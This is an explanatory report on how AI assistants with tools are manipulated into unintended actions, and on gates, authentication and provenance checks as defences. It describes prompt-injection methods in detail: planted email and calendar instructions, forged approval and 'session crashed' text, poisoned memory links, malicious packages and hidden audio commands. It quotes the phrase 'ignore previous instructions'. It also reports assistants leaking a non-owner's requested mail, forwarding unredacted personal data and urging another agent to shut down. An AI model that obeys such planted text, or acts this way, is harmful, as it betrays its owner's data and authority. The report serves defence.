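# Manipulating AI assistants into unintended actions: command validation, user authentication and behavioural analysis as defences

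## How an assistant turns words into actions

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is a language model connected to tools it can act through, such as a mailbox, a payment system, a browser or a command line. The model itself only produces text, continuing its input one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistant acts only when an ordinary program treats part of that output as a command and carries it out. To misuse an assistant, an attacker therefore has to get the right words into the model's input, and defences can work on those words or on the program that carries out the commands.

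For example, a small firm might have an office assistant that can read and send the firm's email and pay invoices of up to 500 euros to 20 known suppliers. The firm is the assistant's owner, meaning the person or organisation entitled to direct it. Everyone else who can reach it is a non-owner, including anybody who knows the firm's email address. One morning the office manager asks the assistant to pay the invoice that the paper supplier sent that day.

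### One turn of the cycle

Before the manager typed anything, a developer had written standing instructions for the assistant, and the application (the ordinary software around the model) had added a description of each tool: its name, its purpose, the arguments it takes. These descriptions are text too. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, they go into the same message as the system's own instructions, in a syntax the model met in training. The manager's request comes next. The model continues the text, and what comes out is a tool call, a structured command made of a tool's name and its arguments. This one requests today's mail from the paper supplier. The application fetches the email, adds its wording to the end of the text and runs the model again. Now the continuation is something like this:

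`pay_invoice(supplier="Brandt Paper", account="...4471", amount=140.00)`

So far the model has only written a line of text, and no money has moved. OpenAI tells developers that their own code must execute the call and return the result. The application sends the order to the bank, appends the bank's confirmation, and runs the model a third time to produce a sentence telling the manager that the payment went through. Longer tasks repeat this loop many times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, draw the same loop with two optional stages, a lookup in a document store and written reasoning before the call.

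The supplier's email, which nobody at the firm wrote, went into the text in full. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) sorts an assistant's tools with such outside text in mind. Tools that read, such as a mailbox search or a web fetch, bring in a stranger's words. Tools with side effects, such as sending mail or deleting a file, are what the stranger wants to reach. The office assistant has both kinds, which makes it useful and also worth attacking.

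### Why the labels do not hold

Developers label each part of the text with its source. In the harmony format, for example, which OpenAI (2025) published for its open gpt-oss models, special markers open and close each message, and each message has a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritise them in that order, so a tool result, such as the supplier's email, ranks last. After a tool call, the application gives the model the whole history again, with instructions, request, call and result in one continuous string.

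The ranking is a habit that the model picked up in training. No separate component enforces it.

Older software had a similar weakness. Attackers used to type fragments of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into web forms and have the database run them. Parameterised queries largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that a model will process. It works because the model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories of "data" and "instruction".

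Despite their training, the four open models examined in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) internally represent text that sounds like a user's request much like a user's request, whatever its role label. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace left by the label itself. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the labels determined how the models represented text, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, it gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20 percent.

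The trace also correlates with behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out a private file, Ye and colleagues planted the same command in a web page and varied what surrounded it. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent of the time when it registered most.

These four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Training has also helped. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on its model Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are more uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection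 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly in the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for an assistant reading strangers' mail.

Ye and colleagues suspect that such gains come from models memorising what known attacks look like, which would leave them vulnerable to new phrasings. This may be too pessimistic about the newest models, but an attacker can send as many emails as they like, so even a 2 percent success rate is enough for a persistent one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, which seems about right.

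### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler the right to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found them sufficient, and let it overwrite the billing records.

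The compiler used its own right to access that file on behalf of the customer, who had no such right. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Early repairs complicated the rules for opening a file until Hardy counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in them, and each change either opened a security hole or broke some legitimate program. Hardy came to favour capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the customer's own file, but could not hand over one for the billing file because the customer never had one.

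The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler because it makes payments on the firm's authority and accepts text from anyone. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the same parallel. *Kairos* (2026) lists what an attacker would want such a deputy to do with its own privileges: send out private data, put an untrusted value into a trusted argument, make a change that no trusted party requested, or establish a foothold that lasts into later sessions.

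The parallel is not perfect. In Hardy's case, the confusion was over whose authority the compiler was using. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the assistant's confusion is over what its owner meant, because the owner's request to open a page and the commands written on that page reach the model as the same kind of input. This makes the assistant harder to fix. Capabilities fixed the compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage the confusion can do.

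*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as an assistant that uses its own access rights for a properly identified user who lacks them. For example, an employee logs in and asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the assistant does, and it answers. No stranger or planted text is involved. As in the wider use of the term, the system checked the assistant's rights when it should have checked those of the person asking.

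### A small program that checks every action

If the model cannot distinguish between the parties it serves, another component has to check its actions. The design for that component predates Hardy's paper. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson wrote that the controls of the time were designed to contain accidents and errors, without considering malicious users who had legitimate accounts.

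The report's answer was the reference monitor, a trusted mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

These requirements are demanding, as Anderson showed with a commercial machine, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called on the supervisor, a part of the operating system that mostly ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. If the supervisor is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

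In an assistant, such a monitor fits naturally between the tool call that the model writes and the code that would run it. This program, called a gate, compares the call with fixed rules and returns allow, ask or block. An email can change what the model proposes but not the gate's rules. A second language model in the same position may well be useful, but it fails Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor because nobody knows how to test a language model completely.

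The requirement that the monitor run every time is easy to break without noticing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states it for assistants as a rule that the model may reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. The condition fails when an assistant retrieves memories from earlier sessions or operates a browser that the monitor does not control. Suppose the monitor checks every use of the office assistant's payment tool, and someone later gives the assistant a browser in which the firm is logged in to its bank. The monitor still checks the payment tool, but the assistant can now also make payments through the browser without any check.

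### What counts as an unintended action

An unintended action is one that the owner or operator neither asked for nor would have authorised. The operator is whoever deploys the assistant and sets its rules, which here is probably the firm or its software supplier.

Aljumaily and colleagues use a stricter standard in their experiments. They treat the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent, and no call with side effects may differ from what that request authorises. This standard is easier to test and works well against outside threats, but less well when the user is the threat. If a clerk has the assistant pay a friend's fake invoice, the call matches the request exactly, even though the firm would never have authorised it. This is why the definition is tied to the owner.

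An honest mistake differs from manipulation. Say the assistant misreads the paper invoice and pays 410 euros instead of 140. The firm loses money, but it did want that invoice paid, and nobody chose the error. A manipulator picks the most valuable action within reach and tries again after each failure, so a check that catches 98 errors in 100 may still stop very little manipulation. The distinction is not always clear, because a model can also produce a tool call that nobody wanted or planted. Some defences help with both problems. Popa (2026), in *AI Security Lecture 4*, part of a Berkeley course on computer security, points out that switching off the tools a task does not need also helps when the model hallucinates.

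Jailbreaks are also a separate matter. A jailbreak gets a model to write something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a drug. If the model only produces text, no tool has run, and the owner's money, mail and files are unaffected. But a jailbreak can be the first step in an attack that ends in a tool call, and that attack is within the scope of this report. Wang and colleagues see attackers' goals shifting from producing toxic text towards hijacking actions. Of the 37 attack papers they collected, 30 described attacks meant to corrupt what the system does, but this is little evidence about jailbreaks because their search excluded papers on jailbreaking assistants.

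### An email about a new account

A week later the firm receives another email that appears to come from the paper supplier. It asks the firm to pay the attached invoice for 480 euros into a new bank account. The manager has told the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices, and this is one of them. The email contains no hidden text or strange commands. It may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks.

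Popa uses a similar case in teaching, in which an assistant that only summarises an inbox receives an email with instructions to pay an attacker 1,000 dollars. The remedy is to switch off the payment tool, which summarising does not require. The office assistant needs that tool, so the firm has to ask a more specific question about the payment.

The gate can check whether the command is permitted. This is command validation, which compares a proposed tool call with fixed rules outside the model. The amount is under the limit, so the gate passes the payment if the list of 20 suppliers holds names, but stops it if the list holds account numbers.

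It can also check whether the command came from someone entitled to give it. Authentication establishes who is giving a command, and authorisation decides what that person may have the assistant do. Anderson assumed positive identification of all users at all times. Even when the login is beyond doubt, it is hard to say whether the office assistant's command came from someone entitled to give it, because one tool call combines the manager's request to send the invoices, which the manager is entitled to make, with an account number from whoever wrote the email.

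The firm can also use behavioural analysis to check whether a payment fits the pattern of legitimate use. A first payment to an unknown account, just under the limit and minutes after an email requesting it, deserves a second look, although an honest change of bank would produce the same pattern. Suppose the email's author has an accomplice at the firm, a clerk who is allowed to add suppliers to the list. The clerk adds the new account and then tells the assistant to pay. The payment passes both command validation and user authentication, because the command is permitted and the clerk is entitled to give it, so the firm has only the pattern to go on.

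## List the ways the assistant can be manipulated

A threat list records who could attack a system and how. The firm already has two entries for its office assistant, the stranger who emailed about a new bank account and the clerk who added that account to the supplier list. To find the others, the firm can ask who could have written each piece of the model's input and how it got there.

### Who can put words in front of it

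A practical way to start is to print out everything the model receives during an ordinary task, go through it from top to bottom and write names in the margin. For the office assistant, the notes might look like this:

- Standing instructions: the developer, and anyone who can edit the file that holds them.
- Tool descriptions: whoever wrote each tool, often an outside company.
- Requests: the manager, the clerk, and every member of any chat group the assistant listens to.
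- Tool results: anyone who can email the firm, edit a shared document or publish a web page that the assistant opens.
- Memory: anyone whose words the assistant saved in an earlier session.
- Sound, if the assistant takes spoken commands or transcribes meetings: anyone within earshot, and whoever made the recording.

Wang and colleagues sort such inputs by trust. They count the system's instructions and the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They call document stores and training data "partially trusted" because most researchers treat them as safe, but some known attacks start there. This is a reasonable first pass, but it holds only if nobody else can enter text as the user. The firm should check that condition before relying on this classification.

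The next step is to note which tools each person's text could cause the assistant to use. If the firm used one assistant to read the mail and another to pay the invoices, a stranger's email could at worst make a summary inaccurate.

### Talking the assistant into it

Direct manipulation means persuading or deceiving the assistant in conversation, which takes no hidden text or technical skill. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (February 2026) published the fullest record of it in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six assistants with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, files and a command line. Each assistant had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a Discord chat server and a memory stored in text files it could edit. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Nothing restricted their use of tools. For two weeks, twenty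 AI researchers tried to make the assistants misbehave.

The researchers were looking for counterexamples, so their cases show which manipulations are possible against an assistant with no gate. They did not try to estimate how often each one works.

Non-owners often didn't need to trick the assistants. When they asked two of them to run commands, list files and transfer data, the assistants complied with most requests, even those that had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner. They refused mainly requests that looked openly suspicious.

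Another assistant, Ash, disclosed more under pressure. A researcher told it a story about lost emails, rejected every solution it proposed, accused it of a privacy breach and said time was running out. The researcher then asked for a table of all messages since the day before, saying a list would be faster to filter. Ash returned 124 email records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash returned the contents of nine unrelated emails.

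In another test, Shapira and colleagues planted an email containing a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in a fictional owner's mailbox. A non-owner asked the assistant for the Social Security number in the email, and it refused. When the non-owner asked it to forward the whole email instead, it sent everything unredacted. The refusal had depended on the wording of the request. A rule about the data, such as only sending mail from this inbox to its owner, would have stopped both requests.

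Another case began with a real fault, when Ash published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, and Ash offered to remove the name, but the researcher dismissed this and every later offer. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, showed what it had deleted, offered to erase the entire memory file (an offer it then withdrew), and finally agreed to leave the server, after which it stopped answering other users. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it could not block messages and kept answering them.

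Shapira and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness and attention to people's distress, which an attacker can exploit by staying distressed. The model doesn't need to feel guilty for this to work. The episode ended after more than an hour, when the owner told Ash that this was its own server and it could stay. The owner had the authority to stop it at any time, but the system gave that authority no effect until the owner happened to speak up.

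The same group of assistants resisted many attempts that looked more dangerous. One refused more than 14 variations of forged administrator tags and similar disguises. Another refused to alter stored emails, although it had access to the disk that held them. These cases are too few to generalise from, but the requests that succeeded mostly sounded like ordinary favours, which a filter that looks for hostile language may miss.

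The obvious defence is to authenticate users and check what each is authorised to do, since a non-owner should never have been able to order a list of the owner's mail. Authentication must also detect impersonators, since one researcher passed as the owner by changing a display name. Authentication does not help against the clerk, who is entitled to give the order.

### Instructions in what the assistant reads

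Most strangers cannot talk to the office assistant, but they can place instructions in content it will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues first described it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when few assistants could do more than search and summarise. They showed that an attacker could use text hidden in a web page to take control of an application built on a language model, without ever having access to that application.

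Two years later, the assistants under attack could take more actions. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, describes attacks on Google's assistant Gemini through calendar invitations. The attacker puts instructions in the title of an invitation. When the user asks what is on today, Gemini fetches the calendar, and the title enters the model's input along with the other calendar data. In one version, the attacker instructed Gemini to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks" and then operate devices in the user's home. Attackers could also put instructions in emails and shared documents.

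Google added defences after the researchers reported the attack. The delay in the attack still matters, because a check limited to the latest message will cover only the user's thanks and miss the invitation several turns earlier.

Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on", and that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. An office assistant that sorts mail before anyone arrives could be attacked this way.

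How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the channel. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran OpenClaw on a real server with working email, chat, web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all under their control. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models. Each attack had one of five goals:

- emailing out files related to the wallet
- switching off the server's firewall
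- downloading and running a script
- sending an outsider a summary of the inbox
- transferring cryptocurrency

An attack counted as a success only if the planted content influenced the assistant and the goal was reached. A language model judged the records, and where a goal left traces, such as a sent email or a transaction, the researchers checked those too. These are the success rates in percent:

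| Channel | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Document on the server | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Code repository | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

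The bottom row is less informative than it looks because it depends on how many attacks the researchers assigned to each channel. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 came from group chats. In the other channels, it failed against 3 of 154 attacks (about 2 percent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against 35 (about 23 percent). So the choice of model matters a good deal in some channels but not at all in group chat.

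Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code and found that it passed group chat messages from any member to the model under the role "user", the same label it gave the owner's requests. It labelled emails and files as tool results. Attackers in the group therefore did not need to hide or disguise their instructions. They told the assistant directly what to do, even from accounts that could not have messaged it privately.

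LivePI classes this as indirect injection, but it has more in common with the non-owners' requests in *Agents of Chaos*. Training a model to rank tool results below the user will not help if the application labels a stranger as the user. The fix belongs in the application, which has the sender's account and should pass it to the gate. Fifteen attacks on one program with its default group settings cannot show that other assistants have the same flaw, but it is easy to check for.

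The document attack is harder to defend against. The user asked the assistant to open a to-do list, complete the items in order and report back, but an attacker had added an item to the list. A rule to ignore instructions in files would have blocked the attack, but it would also have stopped the assistant from doing the task. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and argue that most benchmarks leave them out. A defence can therefore score well on those benchmarks by making the assistant ignore every instruction it reads in files or other content, yet fail in real use, where some tasks require following those instructions.

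Many of the planted texts in LivePI resembled routine office messages. One kind included a fabricated record of reviewers all approving the action. Another claimed that the session had crashed after the user agreed, and told the assistant to resume without asking the user again. These forgeries will work on some models some of the time unless the system accepts approval only through a channel that email senders cannot write to.

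For the firm, the useful defence against indirect injection is to trace where a command's contents came from. A provenance label records the source of a piece of data and whether the firm trusts it, so it would show that the new account number came from an email. A fixed rule can then block payments to any account number labelled as coming from an email, however reasonable the email sounds.

Real attacks could probably succeed more often than LivePI's figures show. The researchers reused ten written templates across email, documents and the web, whereas a determined attacker would revise the wording after each failure. Wang and colleagues report that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used a program to search for wording that works, while tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates. However, newer models have replaced the ones in the table, which would tend to lower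 the success rate.

### Instructions that stay

An email can do harm when the assistant reads it, while text in a tool description, a settings file or the assistant's memory can do harm again each time the assistant loads it.

Tool descriptions deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they can sit in the same message as the system's own instructions. A dishonest toolmaker may therefore be able to write where the firm's owner cannot. Skill files, which teach an assistant how to do a particular job, carry a similar risk. Shapira and colleagues cite Schmotz and colleagues (2025), who found that such files allow very simple injections, including ones that send data out. A firm can reduce this risk by allowing only reviewed tools and skills, and by reviewing them again when their text changes.

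The best documented case of planted memory also involves Ash. A researcher who was not its owner proposed that they write a "constitution" for the chat server together. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher controlled the document, which was on a public website, and later made additions, including invented holidays with prescribed behaviour for each. On one of them, assistants were supposed to test security by getting other assistants to shut down.

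When the researcher told Ash to check what day it was, Ash read the document and tried to talk another assistant into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent another assistant the link without being asked.

The researcher used conversation to get the link into Ash's memory, and could then change Ash's instructions without speaking to it. Reviewing the memory file would have shown only a link, because the harmful text was stored elsewhere and did not exist yet when Ash saved the link. This attack is a good reason to label saved text with its original source, to treat a linked page as untrusted each time the assistant opens it, and to require the owner's approval for changes to standing instructions.

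An assistant can sometimes be manipulated without anyone starting a conversation. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that the periodic checks OpenClaw runs in the background can silently put harmful content into memory.

The code repository attacks in LivePI did not depend on the model obeying any text. The researchers published a software package that looked like a set of developer's tools and ran its harmful part as soon as a program loaded it. The assistant only had to install or load the package during an ordinary programming task. Against four of the five models, all four attacks worked. A gate that checks only the request to install a package has little reason to block it, so the firm needs a list of permitted sources and a closed-off environment in which new code can do no damage.

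### Instructions hidden in sound

Some assistants now process speech without first turning it into a transcript that someone could inspect. In 2026, two groups tested what attacks this allows, making different assumptions about the attacker.

An attacker can supply a tampered recording that a user then asks an assistant to work with, for example by transcribing a meeting or identifying a song. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. The researchers changed the waveform of a 15-second clip in many small steps, using the model's internal calculations to find changes that made the output they wanted more likely. They shaped the changes to resemble the natural echo of a room. To make a clip work whatever the user asked, they prepared it with 100 different requests and then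 tested it with 100 new ones.

Across 13 models, the average success rate ranged from 79 to 96 percent, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Three of the models could use tools, and the clips made them search the web, download files, or read a calendar and email its contents. One of them, Voxtral-Mini, carried out the calendar attack only 59 percent of the time, mostly because it tended to ask the user before sending the email. This is slight evidence in favour of confirmation, although it wasn't designed as a defence here.

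The attacker needs access to the internals of the target model or a closely related model, but many developers publish theirs. Chen and colleagues played clips that had already worked on open models to commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. On two of these agents, the clips triggered unauthorised tool use in 58 and 65 percent of attempts.

An attacker with only a loudspeaker can also mix a second command into the user's speech while the user is talking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised this second command in ten ways, for example by moving it into ultrasound, distorting it into something like background noise, or speaking it in a foreign language. The foreign-language command is audible, and relies on the user not understanding it. They tested 11 models with simulated tools and recorded which command each model followed.

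The attacks' average success rate ranged from 26.95 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69.10 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Without an attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42 percent of the user's own commands correctly, against 93 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, so some attacks on it probably failed just because it misinterpreted the command. Its lower rate is therefore weak evidence that it is safer. Success varied even more with how the command was disguised, from an average of 6 percent for whispering to 82 percent for one ultrasonic method.

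Liu and colleagues also built a defence that splits the sound into separate tracks, checks whether the voices match, and blocks the request if a second voice appears to be giving instructions. It cut the success of every attack method, but it wrongly flagged 35 percent of legitimate commands when the background noise was a meeting room with several people talking, and none when it was a public station. The researchers expect the defence to do worse against a recording or a good imitation of the user's own voice.

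Until better defences exist, voice assistants should probably not be able to transfer money based on sound alone. Asking aloud for confirmation is a weak safeguard because an attacker who plays the command through a loudspeaker can also play a "yes". A confirmation prompt on the owner's screen avoids this.

### Attempts and successes in the wild

All of these attacks came from researchers. To find out what other people are doing, several groups have searched the public web for planted instructions. Most of their figures count attempts, whether or not they worked, so they are easy to misread.

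In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and reviewed the matches. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instances. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that a browser never displays.

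Few of them were attempts to rob anyone. The researchers gave some instances more than one purpose, but the counts are lopsided enough for this not to matter much:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, nearly all by making it produce garbage.
- 4,093 told it not to use personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to expose visitors that were bots.
- 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a person.
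- 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

Many of these manipulations come from site owners who want to keep automated readers away. An office assistant that opens one of their pages for an innocent reason gets the same treatment as a scraper.

To measure how often these attacks succeed, Khodayari and colleagues ran a separate experiment of 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at a rate of up to 8 percent. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Developers often reduce pages to plain text to save on processing, and this result suggests that doing so removes some protection. The trials tested only summaries, so they do not show how often a model would go on to misuse a tool.

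Google searched the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but its post does not give the starting number. Most of the injections Google found were crude, apparently written by individuals playing pranks or experimenting. Google saw no large-scale use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

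Security companies present the problem as more serious, but they base this on fewer examples. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, calls the technique "actively weaponized". Its main example is a page found in December 2025 that advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it, using tricks such as zero-size text and white letters on a white background. It was plainly the work of a real scammer, but Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working ad reviewer. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten more attempts from live websites, some aimed at financial fraud or the theft of access keys.

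The firm should take little comfort from this. A search for telltale phrases finds only the attacks that use them, and the email about the supplier's new account contains none. Public archives also leave out private mail and chat groups, where an attacker targeting a particular firm would go. The surveys do show that a keyword filter is an unreliable way to detect attacks. Of the 31,206 passages that matched Khodayari and colleagues' phrases, about half were harmless, many of them in tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

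### The list as a table

A firm that is starting its own list could begin with these entries and delete the channels its assistant does not have.

| Manipulation | Who can try it | Documented case | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a non-owner | Anyone who can message the assistant | 124 email records disclosed (Shapira and colleagues) | Authentication and authorisation |
| Deception or emotional pressure | Anyone who can hold a conversation with it | Escalating concessions after a complaint (Shapira and colleagues) | Authorisation, and fixed rules that no conversation can change |
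| Group message labelled as the user's | Any member of the group | 15 of 15 attacks, on all five models (Zhao and colleagues) | Passing the sender's identity to the gate |
| Instructions in an email, document or web page | Anyone whose content it reads | 2 to 20 percent success by email (Zhao and colleagues) | Provenance labels and command validation |
| Instructions in a tool description or skill file | Whoever wrote the tool or skill | Skill files that send data out (Schmotz and colleagues) | Reviewed tools only |
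| Instructions planted in memory or settings | Anyone whose text it saves | The editable "constitution" (Shapira and colleagues) | Provenance labels, and owner approval of changes |
| Harmful code in a software package | Whoever publishes the package | 2 to 4 of 4 attacks, depending on the model (Zhao and colleagues) | Permitted sources and isolation |
| Commands hidden in sound | Anyone within earshot or supplying a recording | Unauthorised tool use by commercial voice agents (Chen and colleagues) | Confirmation on a screen |

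## Restrict the commands it may issue

The tool call is the easiest part of a model's output to check because its structure is fixed. But validation is only as effective as its rules, so most of the effort in command validation is in writing narrow ones.

### Writing the rules

The firm can write the rules for its office assistant in six steps.

1. Remove the tools it does not need. The assistant has to read mail, send mail and pay invoices. If it came with a browser, a command line or a tool for editing the supplier list, the firm should disconnect them, since no email can misuse a tool that isn't there.
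2. Deny by default. The gate blocks every call that no rule permits. If a software update adds a tool, that tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule for it. With a list of forbidden commands instead, it would be open from the first day.
3. Fix the type and range of each argument. An amount is a number above zero and no higher than 500. An account is the one the firm has on file for that supplier. An email has one recipient, not a list of them.
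4. Bring arguments to a standard form before comparing them. People write the same account number with and without spaces, and the same file can have several paths. The gate should convert each argument to one agreed form, compare that, and pass the converted version on to the tool. If it passes on the original, the tool may interpret it differently from the gate.
5. Bind permissions to the current task. An assistant that has to pay one invoice does not need permission to pay all 20 suppliers. The permission should cover one payment to one supplier and lapse when the task ends.
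6. Cap the totals for each session. Ten payments of 490 euros all pass a limit of 500 euros per payment. The gate that Zhao and colleagues built for LivePI also has a circuit breaker, which blocks all further calls once it has blocked too many in one session. This limits an attacker who keeps trying.

The finished rules are short:

```
read_mail      allow  any message in the firm's inbox
send_mail      allow  one recipient, from the firm's address book
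               ask    any other single recipient
pay_invoice    allow  if all of these hold:
                        the supplier is one of the 20 on the list
                        the account is the one on file for that supplier
                        the amount is above 0 and at most 500.00
                        the current task includes paying this supplier
                        this task has not paid this supplier already
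                        the session's payments total at most 1,500.00
anything else  block
```

Before the assistant opens any mail, the application has to record which supplier the manager named. If it did this afterwards, the author of an email could influence which supplier it recorded, and the conditions about the task would not work.

### Three proposed payments

On the first morning, the model proposes to pay Brandt Paper's invoice by sending 140 euros to the account on file. The payment meets every condition, so the gate allows it.

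Suppose the invoice email also contained planted text, and the model then proposed paying 450 euros to the firm's cleaning company at its real account. The supplier is on the list, the account matches and the amount is within the limit. But the manager asked only for the paper invoice to be paid, so the gate blocks the call.

A week later, the email about the new bank account arrives, and the model proposes paying 480 euros to Brandt Paper at that account. The account is not the one on file, so the gate blocks this payment too. If Brandt Paper really has changed banks, the gate has blocked a legitimate payment. Someone at the firm then has to phone the supplier, on a number the firm already had, and update the record by hand.

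Task-bound permissions can only be as narrow as the request. That morning the manager had asked the assistant to deal with "the morning's invoices" without naming any suppliers. This could cover all 20 suppliers, in which case the payment to the cleaning company would have passed.

### What each kind of check stops

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much each refinement of the rules helps. They wrote 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools, covering office work and industrial control, and built four increasingly strict gates. The loosest checks only whether a tool is on a permitted list. The next two also check the tool's arguments, one naively and the other with code hardened against disguised arguments. The strictest permits only what the current task needs and also restricts where confidential data may go.

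The researchers then collected 33 attack variants that would cause harm if nothing stopped them. Many disguise an argument, for example by adding the attacker's address to a list of recipients, using a web address that resembles a permitted one, or giving a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. A separate program assessed each action by its effect, independently of the gates.

| Gate | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks carried out, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks carried out, Qwen2.5-7B | Simulated persistent attacker | Simulated hijacked model |
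|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Permitted tools only | 27 | 42% | 67% | 85% | 92% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% | 85% | 92% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 31% | 62% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 1% | 8% | 8% | 23% |

These columns rest on different kinds of evidence. For the count of variants, the researchers ran the gates' actual code on the attacks without a language model. The two Qwen columns come from running small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 156 attacked episodes for each gate. In the last two columns, a formula replaces the model. The persistent attacker gets 25 attempts and remembers which variants the gate blocked, and the hijacked model tries every attack in the collection.

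With the real models, naive and hardened checks look equally good because the planted texts in those runs all used the same form for command arguments. Against a simulated attacker who varies the form, the naive gate fails in 85 percent of campaigns and the hardened one in 31 percent. A firm that tests its gate with a fixed set of attacks could easily conclude that the naive checks are good enough.

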